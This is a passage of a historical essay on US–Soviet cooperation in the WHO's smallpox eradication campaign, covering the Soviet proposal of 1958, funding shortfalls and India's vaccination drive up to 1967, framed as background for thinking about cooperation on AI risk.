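# United States–Soviet cooperation in smallpox eradication, and what it implies for cooperation on AI risk

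## What was the smallpox campaign, and where did the superpowers stand before 1958?

Between 1959 and 1980, the United Nations' World Health Organization (WHO) ran a campaign that rid the world of smallpox, one of the deadliest infectious diseases in history. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign and the United States later joined it, although the two were Cold War rivals throughout. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), calls it arguably the most successful collaboration between the superpowers in Cold War history. *Smallpox Eradication*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents it as a model for the United States and China today. Whether it supports hopes for cooperation between rivals on risks from artificial intelligence (AI) depends on why each side took part and how far smallpox was unusually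 easy to agree on.

### The disease and its vaccine

The variola virus caused smallpox and spread in droplets, mostly between people who were face to face. Patients first had fever and aches, then a few days later a rash, heaviest on the face and limbs. Over about two weeks, the spots filled with pus and then scabbed over. Survivors were scarred for life, and some went blind. About 30% of unvaccinated patients died, according to *Clinical Signs and Symptoms of Smallpox*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A milder form, variola minor, killed about 1% of patients.

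Manela cites an estimate of 300 million smallpox deaths in the twentieth century, but warns that most occurred in places and years with few reliable records. In 1959 smallpox was probably still endemic (spreading continuously, without fresh arrivals from abroad) in 59 countries and territories of Africa, Asia and South America, which held 59% of the world's people. This reconstruction comes from *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter by Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues (1988) in the WHO's official history. National records for 1959 showed only 96,571 cases, even after the WHO had revised the figures upwards. The usual estimate for 1967 is two million deaths, so governments were clearly recording only a small fraction of cases.

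Eradication means permanently reducing a disease to zero cases worldwide through deliberate effort, so that routine vaccination can stop. According to CSIS, a disease is a candidate if people can recognise its symptoms anywhere, it has no host other than humans, and a vaccine or some other measure can stop it. Smallpox met all three conditions, and survivors were immune for life. Because each patient either died or became immune within weeks, the virus had to keep infecting new people to persist. If vaccination prevented that, transmission ended, and no animal or carrier without symptoms could restart it.

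Earlier campaigns had failed on these points. From 1909 the Rockefeller philanthropies tried to eradicate hookworm, a parasite people pick up from soil, and extended the work to 52 countries, but careful studies later found that infection rates had barely changed. They also tried to eradicate yellow fever, mistakenly believing that no animal harboured the virus. Health workers fighting yaws, a bacterial skin disease, could not spot infected people who had no symptoms.

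The smallpox vaccine, by contrast, was old and well understood. In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner found that material from cowpox, a related infection of cattle, protected people against smallpox without the risk of giving them the disease. The vaccine's main practical weakness was that it spoiled in heat. By the early 1950s laboratories could freeze-dry it so that it kept its strength in hot climates without refrigeration, but few countries yet used the dried form.

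Rich countries had mostly driven smallpox out by then, but they kept vaccinating for fear of importations, cases brought in by people infected abroad. In 1947 a visitor who came by bus from Mexico brought the disease to New York, causing an outbreak of nine cases. The city vaccinated 6.3 million people in a month, and six of them died of complications from the vaccine.

### The WHO, and the Soviet walkout

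The Soviet Union helped found the WHO in April 1948, after sitting with the United States on the eighteen-country commission that had prepared the agency since 1946. According to the WHO's *World Health Assembly* page, all member states may attend the yearly Assembly, which sets policy, appoints the Director-General and approves the budget. A smaller Executive Board carries out the Assembly's decisions, and the Director-General runs the staff.

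An Assembly resolution is much weaker than a line in the Assembly's budget. In a resolution, members recommend a course of action to governments, which may ignore it, or ask the Director-General to do some work. The budget funds that work from dues the Assembly assesses on each member, and governments can add voluntary contributions. Members can therefore adopt an ambitious goal unanimously and fund almost none of it. When the Assembly asked the Director-General in 1954 to help countries control smallpox, it added the words "within budgetary limitations".

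The Soviet Union left the WHO within a year of its founding. In February 1949 it told the organization that it no longer considered itself a member, and the Ukrainian and Byelorussian Soviet republics, which had their own seats, did the same, according to *The World Health Organization (WHO)*, a chapter in the United Nations yearbook for 1948–49. Other governments in the Soviet bloc followed. Some histories date the Soviet departure to 1948.

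In its telegram, Moscow complained that the WHO's "swollen administrative machinery" cost members too much and that its work against disease was poor. The complaint about cost is hard to take at face value because the Soviet Union had never paid its dues, as New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle reported in *Russia Walks Out of Health Organisation* (1949). Manela says the grievance was that too little of the WHO's help went to Eastern Europe, while CSIS describes a protest against American influence. In a Korean-language study, 노 (2024) points out that historians have tended to infer a Cold War motive from the date alone, because relations were souring everywhere in 1949. That motive is plausible, but the timing does little to prove it.

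Brock Chisholm, the Canadian who was the WHO's first Director-General, refused to accept the resignations. Another press report, *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation of the United Nations* (1949), carried his reply that it was too early to judge an agency after four months of organising in 1948 and a few weeks of 1949. His refusal also had a legal basis, because the WHO's constitution had no provision for leaving and only the United States had reserved a right to withdraw when it joined. The WHO therefore treated the absent governments as inactive members and kept charging them dues, which later made it easy for them to come back.

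### Smallpox refused, malaria chosen

In 1953, his last year in office, Chisholm proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The agency had spent much of its first years answering requests from individual countries, and he wanted a common programme that would show every member what the WHO was for. The price was modest. For five years, the programme would need about US$131,000 a year, around 1.4% of the WHO's regular budget spending in 1955.

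The United States and the United Kingdom resisted, as did Australia, Belgium, El Salvador, South Africa, Venezuela, and two countries where smallpox was endemic, India and Pakistan. No Soviet delegates were present. The opposing delegates held that smallpox was a regional or even local problem and that too little was known about it. The British delegate called the task vast and complicated, and feared that a campaign might be uneconomical and do nothing for the WHO's prestige. The United States thought a campaign would be too expensive and complicated, according to the Science History Institute, a museum and library in Philadelphia.

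Several delegates raised a better objection the following year, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020). They doubted that eradication was technically possible and asked why some countries still had endemic smallpox after major vaccination drives. Chisholm's small budget did not obviously address that problem.

The Assembly sent the idea out for study. Only the WHO's regional committee for the Americas showed any enthusiasm. Chisholm's successor, Marcolino Candau of Brazil, wrote to all member states offering help with smallpox control, but just two asked for a consultant. In May 1955 the Assembly dropped the matter with a brief resolution urging governments to vaccinate, where necessary, as part of their ordinary public health work.

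Fenner and colleagues write in the official history that the idea was "quietly buried". Bhattacharya and Campani disagree, citing earlier Assembly resolutions on smallpox in 1948 and 1950, and continued calls for research and mass vaccination, as signs that members had postponed a campaign rather than abandoned it. They also distrust the official history because Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, who helped write it, had run the campaign themselves and made little of the work others had done before them. Their distrust seems reasonable, but the WHO's spending supports the official history on this point. From 1955 to 1958, 0.4% of all the money available to the WHO went to smallpox.

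Work continued in the Americas, where governments had agreed in 1950 to clear smallpox from the region. Fred Soper, the American who headed the WHO's regional office, had urged them to do so. The office never spent more than $75,000 a year on the effort before 1966, and the governments paid most of the cost. By the end of 1958, transmission had stopped, or nearly stopped, everywhere in the region except Brazil, Colombia and Ecuador. This result, which nobody could have known in 1953, suggests that Chisholm's proposal had been less extravagant than it sounded.

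The Assembly that set smallpox aside in 1955 also committed the WHO, almost without dissent, to eradicating malaria, a parasitic disease carried by mosquitoes. Teams would spray the inside walls of every house with the insecticide DDT twice a year for three to five years, until transmission had nearly ceased, and then find and treat the remaining cases. Mosquitoes had already begun to develop resistance to DDT, and supporters argued that the world therefore had to eradicate malaria quickly, while DDT still worked. The programme left out most of Africa south of the Sahara, where malaria was worst, and the WHO said little about the omission.

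Here the money followed the resolution. Fenner and colleagues give the sums that the WHO spent from all its sources:

| Year | Malaria (US$) | Smallpox (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,402,000 | 47,000 |
| 1956 | 3,870,000 | 79,000 |
| 1957 | 9,673,000 | 79,000 |
| 1958 | 13,664,000 | 113,000 |

Members preferred to tackle malaria, though it was harder and more expensive to eradicate than smallpox, partly because many senior people in the WHO and in national health services had started out in mosquito control. DDT was also new and exciting, whereas the smallpox vaccine was 150 years old. Most of those who believed in eradication also worked in Brazil or the United States, where the mild form of smallpox prevailed. Belief in the malaria plan was so strong that doubts were unwelcome. Wilbur Downs, a researcher with six years' experience in Mexico, recalled that when he raised some technical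 problems at a meeting in the health ministry there, Soper strode over, took him by the neck and shook him.

The malaria programme also had American backing. In 1957 John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, gave the WHO $5 million for malaria eradication. The agency's entire working budget that year was $10.7 million, according to *The World Health Organization (WHO)* in the United Nations yearbook for 1957. The historian Marcos Cueto, whose book on the campaign in Mexico is reviewed in *Malaria eradication in Mexico*, argues that Washington saw the programme more as a way to fight communism, and even as a business opportunity, than as a public service.

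The Soviet Union had no part in this and was absent when the Assembly adopted the programme. It had been fighting malaria at home since the 1920s by monitoring and treating cases through local health stations, draining and filling mosquito breeding sites, and using insecticide as one tool among several. After the country returned to the WHO, its delegates openly criticised campaigns that relied on mass spraying, as *Seeing Cellular Debris, Remembering a Soviet Method* recounts.

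### The Soviet return

The Soviet return to the WHO took almost two years. On 9 July 1955 the Soviet delegate to a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Pavel Kumykin, announced that his government would resume its activity in the WHO, whose work it now considered valuable. By then the Soviet Union owed an estimated $3.7 million in dues, according to The Press' *World Health Organisation* (1955). The World Health Assembly let the returning governments pay only a fraction of their arrears and return without reapplying for membership, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026).

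Historians usually connect the Soviet return to the World Health Organization with peaceful coexistence, the policy under which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev competed with the West without war and rejoined international bodies. Some tie it more closely to the political mood after Khrushchev's 1956 speech against Stalin. But Kumykin announced the return in 1955, so the speech cannot explain the decision, though it may have made the return easier.

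The United Nations yearbook records Soviet delegates at the Assembly of May 1957, along with delegations from Albania, Bulgaria and Poland, although Manela and CSIS both treat the Assembly of May 1958 as the first the Soviets attended after the break. The Soviets therefore had a year to observe the agency, whose largest undertaking relied heavily on American money, before they brought it their own proposal.

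### The campaign in dates

- May 1958: the Soviet Union proposes global smallpox eradication at the Assembly, which meets that year in Minneapolis.
- May 1959: the Assembly adopts the goal, and the programme formally begins.
- May 1965: President Lyndon Johnson announces American support.
- January 1967: the WHO starts the Intensified Programme, the phase with real money and staff.
- 26 October 1977: the last natural case comes to light in Merka, Somalia, a date and place given by Live Science's *Smallpox*. A laboratory accident in Birmingham, England, caused a few more infections in 1978 and one death.
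- December 1979: an international commission certifies that smallpox has disappeared from nature.
- May 1980: the Assembly declares the disease eradicated.

Over those years the United States provided much of the money, the Soviet Union provided most of the vaccine, and health workers in the endemic countries did most of the vaccinating.

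## Why did the Soviet Union propose eradication in 1958?

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister who took the proposal to the World Health Assembly, had spent much of the 1950s working out which diseases his country could eliminate. His government had its own reasons to favor the idea. Soviet delegates stated some at the Assembly, and historians have inferred others from the politics of the time.

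### Zhdanov's earlier work

*Viktor Mikhailovich Zhdanov and the eradication of smallpox* (Popov, Capasso and Naraeva, 2022) traces Zhdanov's career. The son of a country doctor, he trained in Kharkiv, in Soviet Ukraine, and wrote his doctoral dissertation on hepatitis. His early work in the south of the Soviet Union included quarantine measures against infections from abroad. He joined the health ministry in Moscow at the start of the 1950s and took charge of controlling communicable diseases. Later writers have alleged that he had a part in Soviet biological weapons work.

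Two Soviet successes encouraged Zhdanov, according to Fenner and colleagues in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*. In 1932, a ten-year campaign had cleared the Central Asian republics of guinea worm, a parasite that people swallow in drinking water, and in 1936 smallpox had stopped spreading within the country. Zhdanov began studying which other infectious diseases the country could eliminate, and published on the subject in 1952. He reasoned that a government could spend more for a few years to eliminate a disease and then never have to pay to control it again. In 1956 he lectured on eliminating infectious diseases to a national congress in Leningrad.

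### From the March draft to Minneapolis

Drawing on the WHO's archives, Bhattacharya and Campani found that the Soviet government had shared a first version of the proposal with supporters on the headquarters staff on 6 March 1958, before the Assembly met. In that draft, it asked the Director-General to set up a special section to help countries with smallpox control. The Soviet delegation left this request out of the final version, which it submitted on 6 June. The WHO had no separate smallpox office until 1965.

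The Assembly normally met in Geneva, but in 1958 it met in Minneapolis for the WHO's tenth anniversary, at the invitation of Hubert Humphrey, a Minnesota senator who wanted to show American support for the organization. Zhdanov opened by complimenting the hosts with a line from President Thomas Jefferson's 1806 letter to Edward Jenner, "future nations will know by history only that the loathsome small-pox has existed". In the official minutes, the line became a prediction that people would learn of "this disgusting smallpox disease only from ancient traditions", presumably, as Manela suggests, because it had been translated into Russian and back.

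In the report he submitted with the resolution, Zhdanov argued that smallpox was expensive even for countries without the disease, since they had to keep vaccinating everybody. National campaigns, above all the Soviet one, had shown that a government could stop smallpox. He wanted endemic countries to make vaccination compulsory and to use freeze-dried vaccine. The Soviet Union offered the WHO 25 million doses (25 million a year, in Manela's account). It also offered help directly to eight countries, including India, Indonesia and Pakistan.

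The Soviet draft resolution contained a timetable:

- 1958–60: laboratories prepare enough vaccine, and countries train vaccinators.
- 1959–60: countries vaccinate everyone living in the main endemic areas.
- 1961–62: further rounds of vaccination finish the job.

The draft resolution allowed four to five years for eradication, whereas Zhdanov's report allowed ten. Manela largely reconciles the two by reading Zhdanov as expecting smallpox to be "practically eradicated" as a public health problem within five years and to vanish completely within ten. The draft resolution was still more optimistic, since its timetable had eradication complete by 1962.

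Zhdanov's report also recommended the Leicester system, which health officials in that English city had developed in the nineteenth century, when many residents refused compulsory vaccination. The officials looked for cases quickly, isolated the patients, quarantined their contacts and disinfected their homes. Fenner and colleagues think Zhdanov meant the system to speed up mass vaccination, while Manela describes it as his fallback for places where compulsion was impossible. The Soviet delegation left it out of the draft resolution. This was unlucky, because finding cases and vaccinating around them later did more to end smallpox than vaccinating whole populations.

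### What the Assembly agreed to

The Assembly's committee on programme and budget debated the proposal on 11 and 12 June. Delegates from Ecuador and Vietnam reminded the committee of the large outbreaks in 1957 and 1958. Ecuador and the Netherlands considered smallpox eradication as important as malaria eradication and thought it might be easier. Australia and Switzerland worried about how many resources the programme would require. They wanted the Assembly to withhold formal approval until every endemic country had committed its share, a condition that could have postponed the programme for years. Ireland and New Zealand took a milder position, proposing amendments that asked the Director-General to study the costs and practical problems first.

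The committee unanimously accepted the amended text, which became resolution WHA11.54. The Assembly asked for the study and recommended that endemic countries vaccinate their populations in 1959–60, with further rounds in 1961–62. These were the Soviet dates, but they were now only advice to governments. The Assembly also told the Director-General to take into account that smallpox persisted in some places despite repeated vaccination campaigns. Delegates had raised this problem in 1954, and the Soviet plan, which relied on more vaccination, did little to address it.

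Members voted for an idea they had dropped three years earlier, which the historian Nancy Stepan attributes to a general wish to welcome the Soviet Union back. Bhattacharya and Campani find this too simple, and point to the months of preparation and the negotiations behind closed doors. The amendments probably also helped, because by the time delegates voted, a yes vote committed them only to a study.

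Days later the Executive Board accepted the Soviet vaccine and 2 million doses from Cuba, and provided for a Special Account, a fund for voluntary gifts of money and vaccine. Milton Siegel, an Assistant Director-General, drafted a clause requiring the WHO to ensure that donated vaccine was of acceptable quality. No international standard for smallpox vaccine existed until WHO experts drew one up that November.

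The Director-General's study went to the Board in January 1959 and to the Assembly that spring. It estimated that 977 million people lived in endemic areas, excluding China, which was not then a WHO member. At ten US cents a person, vaccinating them all would cost about $97.7 million. The WHO planned to spend $190,640 on smallpox in 1960, about 0.2% of that sum. Nearly half of the $190,640 was for the Americas, mostly for a joint campaign against yaws and smallpox in Haiti. The endemic countries themselves would have to pay the rest of the cost, and their answers to a WHO questionnaire gave only a partial idea of what they could afford.

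Zhdanov argued more forcefully at the 1959 Assembly. He announced that Soviet laboratories were making 100 million doses of heat-resistant vaccine a year and could make three times as many. He now said that, with enough effort, smallpox could be gone in two or three years. Hardly anyone questioned the plan. A South African delegate said that he could not judge whether worldwide eradication was practical without knowing the situation in every other country, but he supported the plan anyway.

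The Assembly unanimously passed resolution WHA12.54, which adopted worldwide eradication as an urgent goal and recommended that countries with smallpox organise eradication programmes as soon as possible. The Assembly accepted the view that vaccinating 80% of a population within four to five years would eliminate the disease there. It asked the Director-General to offer technical advice, collect progress reports and provide for "the necessary activities" in future budgets. It did not specify a sum, set a completion date, or ask countries to report cases or contain outbreaks. No delegate remarked on the gap between $97.7 million and the WHO's budget.

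The resolutions contain only the usual recommendations to governments, which is hard to reconcile with Bhattacharya and Campani's claim that they created a legally binding agreement. WHO officials still cited the resolutions, with some success, when they wanted something from a government or a laboratory.

### The American silence

The United States, the WHO's largest donor, had shown little enthusiasm in Minneapolis. In 1959 its delegation, led by the Surgeon General and including two congressmen, said nothing while others spoke in favour. The vote was unanimous, so the Americans did not oppose the programme, but they gave it no help.

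In Minneapolis the United States had joined 21 other countries in sponsoring a Soviet proposal on the health aspects of atomic energy, so the Americans were not refusing everything Soviet. Smallpox was more awkward because Washington already favoured another eradication campaign, against malaria. Manela cites a briefing paper that American officials wrote in September 1959 for Khrushchev's visit to the United States. They suggested presenting the malaria programme as proof of American support for the WHO, and welcoming further Soviet support for such work. By then each government was inviting the other to help with its own chosen campaign. The briefing paper is good evidence of what Washington wanted four months after the vote, but it does not record why the delegation kept quiet.

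### Importations and the price of protection

The best-documented reason, which Soviet delegates gave themselves, is that travellers kept bringing smallpox into the Soviet Union's Central Asian republics across its long borders with Iran and Afghanistan. The delegates admitted that they had failed to stop this despite heavy spending on surveillance and vaccination. The admission is believable partly because it was inconvenient for a delegation that was also advertising the Soviet victory over smallpox.

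Histories disagree about how many smallpox cases the Soviet Union still had. Manela writes that it counted hundreds a year from importations. The official history by Fenner and colleagues, citing a 1968 publication by Burgasov, gives 537 cases for the whole period from 1950 to 1957. That is an average of about 67 a year, and at most two of those years can have reached 200. The lower figure is better because it has definite dates and a named source. Manela cites the same pages of the official history, so the eight-year total was probably misread as an annual one. Soviet officials may have missed or hidden cases, which makes 537 a minimum, but nothing in these histories supports a figure several times as high.

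Sixty-seven cases a year is very few for a country of some 200 million people, so the illness itself can hardly have troubled the health ministry. The expense was in guarding against it, because one undetected traveller could start an outbreak anywhere. This happened in Moscow in the winter of 1959–60, when Alexey Kokorekin came back from India with smallpox and died. According to Popov and colleagues, 46 people caught the disease and three died, and the authorities imposed a quarantine and began vaccinating the city's population. The outbreak came too late to explain the proposal, but it shows that the fear behind it was reasonable and that a better guard on the Central Asian border would not have been enough.

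Eradication would make such precautions unnecessary, and Soviet delegates made this saving central to their case. The preamble to WHA11.54 gives the full argument, which was that the world was already spending more on controlling smallpox than it would cost to eradicate the disease where it persisted. It is less clear how much this argument mattered in Moscow. Every rich country that vaccinated its population, including the United States, stood to gain in the same way, yet only the Soviet Union made the proposal. The saving was also distant, since the Assembly advised countries with compulsory vaccination to continue it until the disease was eradicated. The Soviet Union was more exposed than most rich countries to smallpox imported across a land border, but such importations had been occurring since at least 1950, so neither they nor the saving explains why the proposal came in 1958.

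### Pride, coexistence and rivalry

Soviet foreign policy helps explain the timing. The Soviet Union had returned to the WHO only the year before, and Manela treats Zhdanov's trip to Minneapolis as an expression of peaceful coexistence. The Jefferson quotation and the proposal on atomic energy fit that reading. But the policy better explains why Soviet delegates attended and brought proposals than why they chose smallpox. Soviet cooperation on disease also began before Khrushchev. The League of Nations had helped the Soviet Union fight typhus after the First World War, years before Moscow joined the League in 1934.

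National pride probably helps to explain the choice. Lenin had signed the decree that made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1919, and Soviet leaders celebrated the end of the disease in 1936 as a credit to the regime. In 1958 Zhdanov was asking the world to do what the Soviet Union had done, by much the same method. His report did not mention the eradication programme in the Americas, then eight years old, or the WHO's own debates of 1953 to 1955. These omissions may have been due to ignorance, because Soviet delegates had missed those debates, but the adopted resolution lists eight earlier WHO decisions on smallpox, so the information was available. The Soviet Union clearly presented the plan with pride, and it is a fairly safe inference that pride was also a reason for making it.

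Manela goes further and calls the proposal a Soviet move to seize the initiative in international health from the American-backed malaria programme. This too is inference, since Manela cites no Soviet document about the smallpox decision. The closest documentary evidence concerns malaria. *Cold War Form, International Content?* (Eby 2025), a study of a Moscow institute for tropical medicine, describes how the Soviet health ministry lobbied the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1959 to contribute more to the malaria programme. The ministry pointed out that the Americans had given at least $7–8 million. The Soviet Union had given 1,000 tons of DDT worth $82,000, less than Poland or West Germany. The ministry argued that goods worth 3–4 million rubles over several years would bring about the "liquidation of the American monopoly" in deciding many questions at the WHO. The Central Committee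 approved 1 million rubles for 1959 and more later, on condition that the goods were of high quality and clearly labelled as Soviet.

These exchanges show that Soviet officials saw health aid as a way to gain influence at America's expense. But they date from the year after the smallpox proposal, and a ministry asking the party for money had good reason to mention American dominance even if that was not its main concern. They also show that the ministry wanted a bigger share in the malaria programme, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moscow wanted to replace it. According to Eby, Soviet malaria experts criticised the reliance on DDT but believed in worldwide malaria eradication and felt obliged to take part. It is likelier that Moscow wanted more influence in the WHO generally, and its own campaign, supplied with Soviet vaccine, was an obvious way to get it.

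### Whose idea was it?

Fenner and colleagues say flatly that the initiative began with Zhdanov. They offer no document from 1958 to prove it, but his study of the early 1950s and his 1956 lecture make it very plausible. Several of them had run the programme alongside epidemiologists whom Zhdanov had trained, and one, Ivan Ladnyi, was a Soviet epidemiologist, so they were well placed to know.

Zhdanov persuaded the Assembly to act sooner than it otherwise would have, perhaps by years, though nobody knows how many. Brock Chisholm had proposed eradication five years earlier, the Americas had been working towards it since 1950, and the growth of air travel was making every country more nervous about importing smallpox. Popov and colleagues quote the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who called Zhdanov "the best person who ever lived" for persuading the Assembly. That praise assumes that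 nobody else would have done so, or not for a long time.

A deputy minister could also hardly have given away 25 million doses of vaccine on his own authority. If the ministry needed the Central Committee's approval for its malaria contribution in 1959, it very probably needed similar approval for the vaccine in 1958. Most plausibly, Zhdanov proposed eradication for medical and economic reasons, and his superiors agreed because it also suited their foreign policy. Only the claim about Zhdanov's reasons has much direct support. Manela worked from American and WHO archives and published Soviet writings, and Bhattacharya and Campani from the WHO's papers. Eby's research covers the internal workings of the Soviet government, but on malaria. No history of the smallpox decision from Soviet archives seems to have appeared, so what Zhdanov told his superiors to win their consent remains unknown.

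## What did the programme achieve before the United States committed to it?

Between 1959 and 1967 the number of countries and territories with endemic smallpox fell from 59 to 31, although for most of that time the WHO had hardly any staff or money for the disease. The Soviet Union complained about this shortage nearly every year, while the United States at first said little. Historians disagree about whether the early programme deserves credit for the decline.

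### One doctor and a secretary

The WHO recruited one medical officer, assisted by a secretary, to coordinate the worldwide programme. For several years they were the WHO's only full-time employees working on smallpox. Its headquarters had 28 professional staff for malaria and five for leprosy, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*. When the medical officer left in June 1963, a colleague took over the work part-time.

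Until 1966 the WHO had only five full-time smallpox advisers in the field, in Liberia, Bolivia, Afghanistan, Kenya and Mali. The first arrived in 1962. Together with Nepal, which had a part-time adviser, these countries had fewer than 40 million people, while about 1.7 billion lived in endemic countries. None of the programmes made significant progress. Bolivia stayed free of smallpox, but it had no cases when its adviser arrived.

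From 1960 to 1965, the WHO and its office for the Americas spent between $76,000 and $188,000 a year on smallpox. From 1960 to 1966, smallpox received 0.6% of all the money available to the WHO and 0.2% of its regular budget.

Voluntary gifts did not fill the gap. By the end of 1963 governments had given the Special Account just $7,880 in cash, all of it from Kuwait, Morocco and Cyprus, and 32 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, 25 million of them from the original Soviet gift. The Soviet Union added nothing to the account after that gift until 1967. Manela writes that Moscow had promised 25 million doses every year. If so, it did not keep the promise through the WHO, preferring to send vaccine directly to India and other countries. The United States gave the account nothing. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, had spent heavily on malaria and refused in 1962 to support another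 mass campaign, though it paid for some vaccine-making equipment.

### A complaint every year

At the 1960 Assembly the Soviet delegate questioned the WHO's figures for smallpox and asked for special surveys. The next year V. N. Butrov complained that the WHO's annual report did not mention the disease in its chapters on Africa and the Americas. In 1962 S. S. Marennikova asked for a separate smallpox budget and regretted that the WHO had not used all the specialists her government had offered. P. M. Kaul, an Assistant Director-General, replied that countries were short of vaccinators and organisation, not experts.

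Neither side had much information. In 1963, after Zhdanov pressed it, the WHO first tried to work out which countries had endemic smallpox. It counted 44 countries, of which 14 were running eradication programmes, 22 had programmes only on paper and eight had done nothing. In 1965 another Soviet delegate, M. A. Akhmeteli, called malaria the WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox its "foster child".

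Other governments were also dissatisfied. In 1961 Peru proposed that the WHO set aside money specifically for smallpox. The Director-General, Marcolino Candau, said he did not see what purpose this would serve. According to Bhattacharya and Campani, the chairman of the meeting pointed out that the Assembly had just committed funds to malaria for three years, and Peru withdrew the proposal. The Assembly appealed for voluntary contributions instead. In 1962 Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) complained that it had received none of the donated vaccine during an epidemic and had to buy some from France at great expense.

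Candau held back partly because the malaria programme was already in trouble, and a second failed eradication campaign would have damaged the WHO further. He had also worked in Brazil and knew that even the 80% vaccination target was impossible in the Amazon. In January 1964 a WHO expert committee raised the target to 100%, because smallpox was persisting in parts of India that had recorded more than 80% coverage. But Indian surveys had already found that the coverage records were wrong. Candau's doubts would have been justified if eradication had required vaccinating everyone.

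### An American proposal

By 1963 the American delegation had begun to speak up. At that year's Assembly one delegate, C. L. Williams, observed that the WHO planned to spend only $227,100 on smallpox in 1964. The WHO then thought that $10 million in outside aid would be enough to eradicate the disease. Williams argued that the regular budget could cover this sum over five years, so the programme need not wait for donations. As the largest contributor to that budget, the United States was offering to pay the largest share.

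Several delegations, including some from Africa, supported Williams, but the idea was not adopted. Bhattacharya and Campani write that it failed to win a majority. Fenner and colleagues do not mention a vote and put more weight on Candau's resistance. In either case, the United States did not block the idea that year.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored a smallpox resolution with Australia, Chile, India and Liberia. It asked Candau for a full plan and called for the regular budget to cover missing vaccine and equipment, if necessary by taking money from less important work. Candau's proposed budget for 1966 still contained less than $200,000 for smallpox.

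American policy was not consistent, however. In 1965 the official position was that the WHO should give only technical help and advice, and that supplies should come from voluntary gifts, direct aid or other United Nations agencies. Williams now introduced a resolution asking Candau to look for the money again. Williams may have gone beyond official policy in 1963, or Washington may have changed its mind. Fenner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

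### India's campaign

India began a national vaccination campaign in 1962. The Soviet Union sent it about 100 million doses of vaccine a year. Between 1961 and 1967 the United States gave rupees worth $23 million, which it had earned by selling food to India, according to *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the WHO's official history. By comparison, the WHO and its office for the Americas spent about $1.2 million on smallpox worldwide from 1960 to 1966. Soviet vaccine and American money were thus supporting the same campaign three years before President Johnson's pledge. Each government gave directly to India, so the two had little or no need to cooperate with each other.

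India still expected a shortfall of 50–100 million doses a year. In April 1963 the WHO's regional director in New Delhi warned Kaul that the WHO had "pushed a government into a vast programme" and would be morally responsible if it failed. After Candau made an emergency appeal in June, fifteen countries pledged about 15 million doses, but by February 1965 the WHO had accepted only 6.6 million, nearly all from Britain and Switzerland.

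Part of the trouble was that the vaccine offered by Peru, France, Egypt and Cambodia failed the WHO's tests. Testing also often took 6 to 18 months, because the laboratory waited until it had enough samples to make the work worthwhile. Some manufacturers gave up waiting and sent the vaccine to other customers, and the process then had to start again with a new batch.

The severity of the vaccine shortage in 1963 is unclear. Fenner and colleagues call India "desperately short of vaccine" that May. But in September K. M. Lal, the director of the Indian campaign, wrote in Swasth Hind (1963), the health ministry's magazine, that demand was "being fully met at present". Lal was writing for a national week promoting vaccination, so he had a reason to play down any shortage. Still, the two accounts are compatible if the appeal was mainly about doses India would need later. By 1966–67 there was certainly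 too little freeze-dried vaccine, and several states were still using the old liquid kind.

The campaign's main problem was that vaccinators kept missing the people most at risk, which more vaccine would not have solved. In the winter of 1962–63, smallpox broke out in part of Delhi where the number of recorded vaccinations exceeded 80% of the population. Surveys found that vaccinators had reached only 63% of the people, and had successfully vaccinated only 54%. Some vaccinators had falsified records, and many had repeatedly vaccinated schoolchildren, who were easy to find, while missing younger children and the poor. Swasth Hind reported 111.8 million vaccinations across India by July 1963, but only 12.3 million of them were first vaccinations.

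India reported 440 million vaccinations between 1962 and 1966. In 1967 it recorded 84,902 cases of smallpox, more than in 1962, though so many cases went unrecorded that the true trend is uncertain. By then the government had disbanded its mass vaccination units, partly to save money. *India and the Himalayan Area* judges that the campaign failed to eradicate smallpox but left behind "an army of workers" that the later, successful campaign could build on.

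### Where smallpox disappeared

Fenner and colleagues later reconstructed where smallpox was endemic at the start and end of this period:

| Continent | Endemic countries and territories, 1959 | Endemic countries and territories, 1967 | Their population, 1959 (millions) | Their population, 1967 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34 | 23 | 198 | 216 |
| Americas | 6 | 1 | 115 | 89 |
| Asia | 19 | 7 | 1,421 | 774 |
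| Total | 59 | 31 | 1,735 | 1,079 |

This is better evidence than the number of reported cases, which did not fall between 1959 and 1963. WHO staff first estimated that governments reported no more than 5% of cases, and later revised the estimate to nearer 1%.

Twenty-nine countries and territories stopped smallpox transmission during these years, while the disease became endemic again in South Africa. The WHO's programme deserves only part of the credit. Nine of the 29, including Iraq, Thailand and Algeria, were already close to stopping transmission in 1959. In Djibouti and Somalia the disease died out without any special campaign. Several former French colonies in Africa had used freeze-dried vaccine from France, which often stopped transmission in thinly populated areas even when many people went unvaccinated.

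Some of the gains did not last, because a country that had run a good campaign could still be reinfected by a neighbour that had not. Smallpox returned to the Central African Republic, Congo and Gabon in 1961–62, several years after they had eliminated it. In 1963 it spread from Brazil to Peru, which had been free of endemic smallpox since 1954.

China accounted for the fall in the population of endemic countries between 1959 and 1967. It had 657 million people in 1959, and it stopped transmission in about 1961 without belonging to the WHO, where the government in Taiwan held China's seat. Excluding China, the population of endemic countries barely changed, going from 1,078 million to 1,079 million, because population growth in the countries that still had smallpox, together with South Africa's relapse, offset the gains in other countries.

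For years, the WHO could not confirm that China had eliminated smallpox. According to *Smallpox and its Eradication*, the official history, WHO staff asked travellers to China to look for people with pockmarked faces and estimate their ages. They received about 15 reports, and all the pockmarked people were adults. In 1975 a doctor in Nepal examined 2,350 Tibetan refugees and found 43 with pockmarks, none of them under 14. None remembered having had smallpox after 1961. Chinese officials saw no need for further proof of something they had done long before, and *Navigating resistance in global health governance* (2024) describes notable resistance to the WHO's attempts to certify China as free of smallpox. China was one of the last two countries certified, in December 1979.

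### Failure or foundation?

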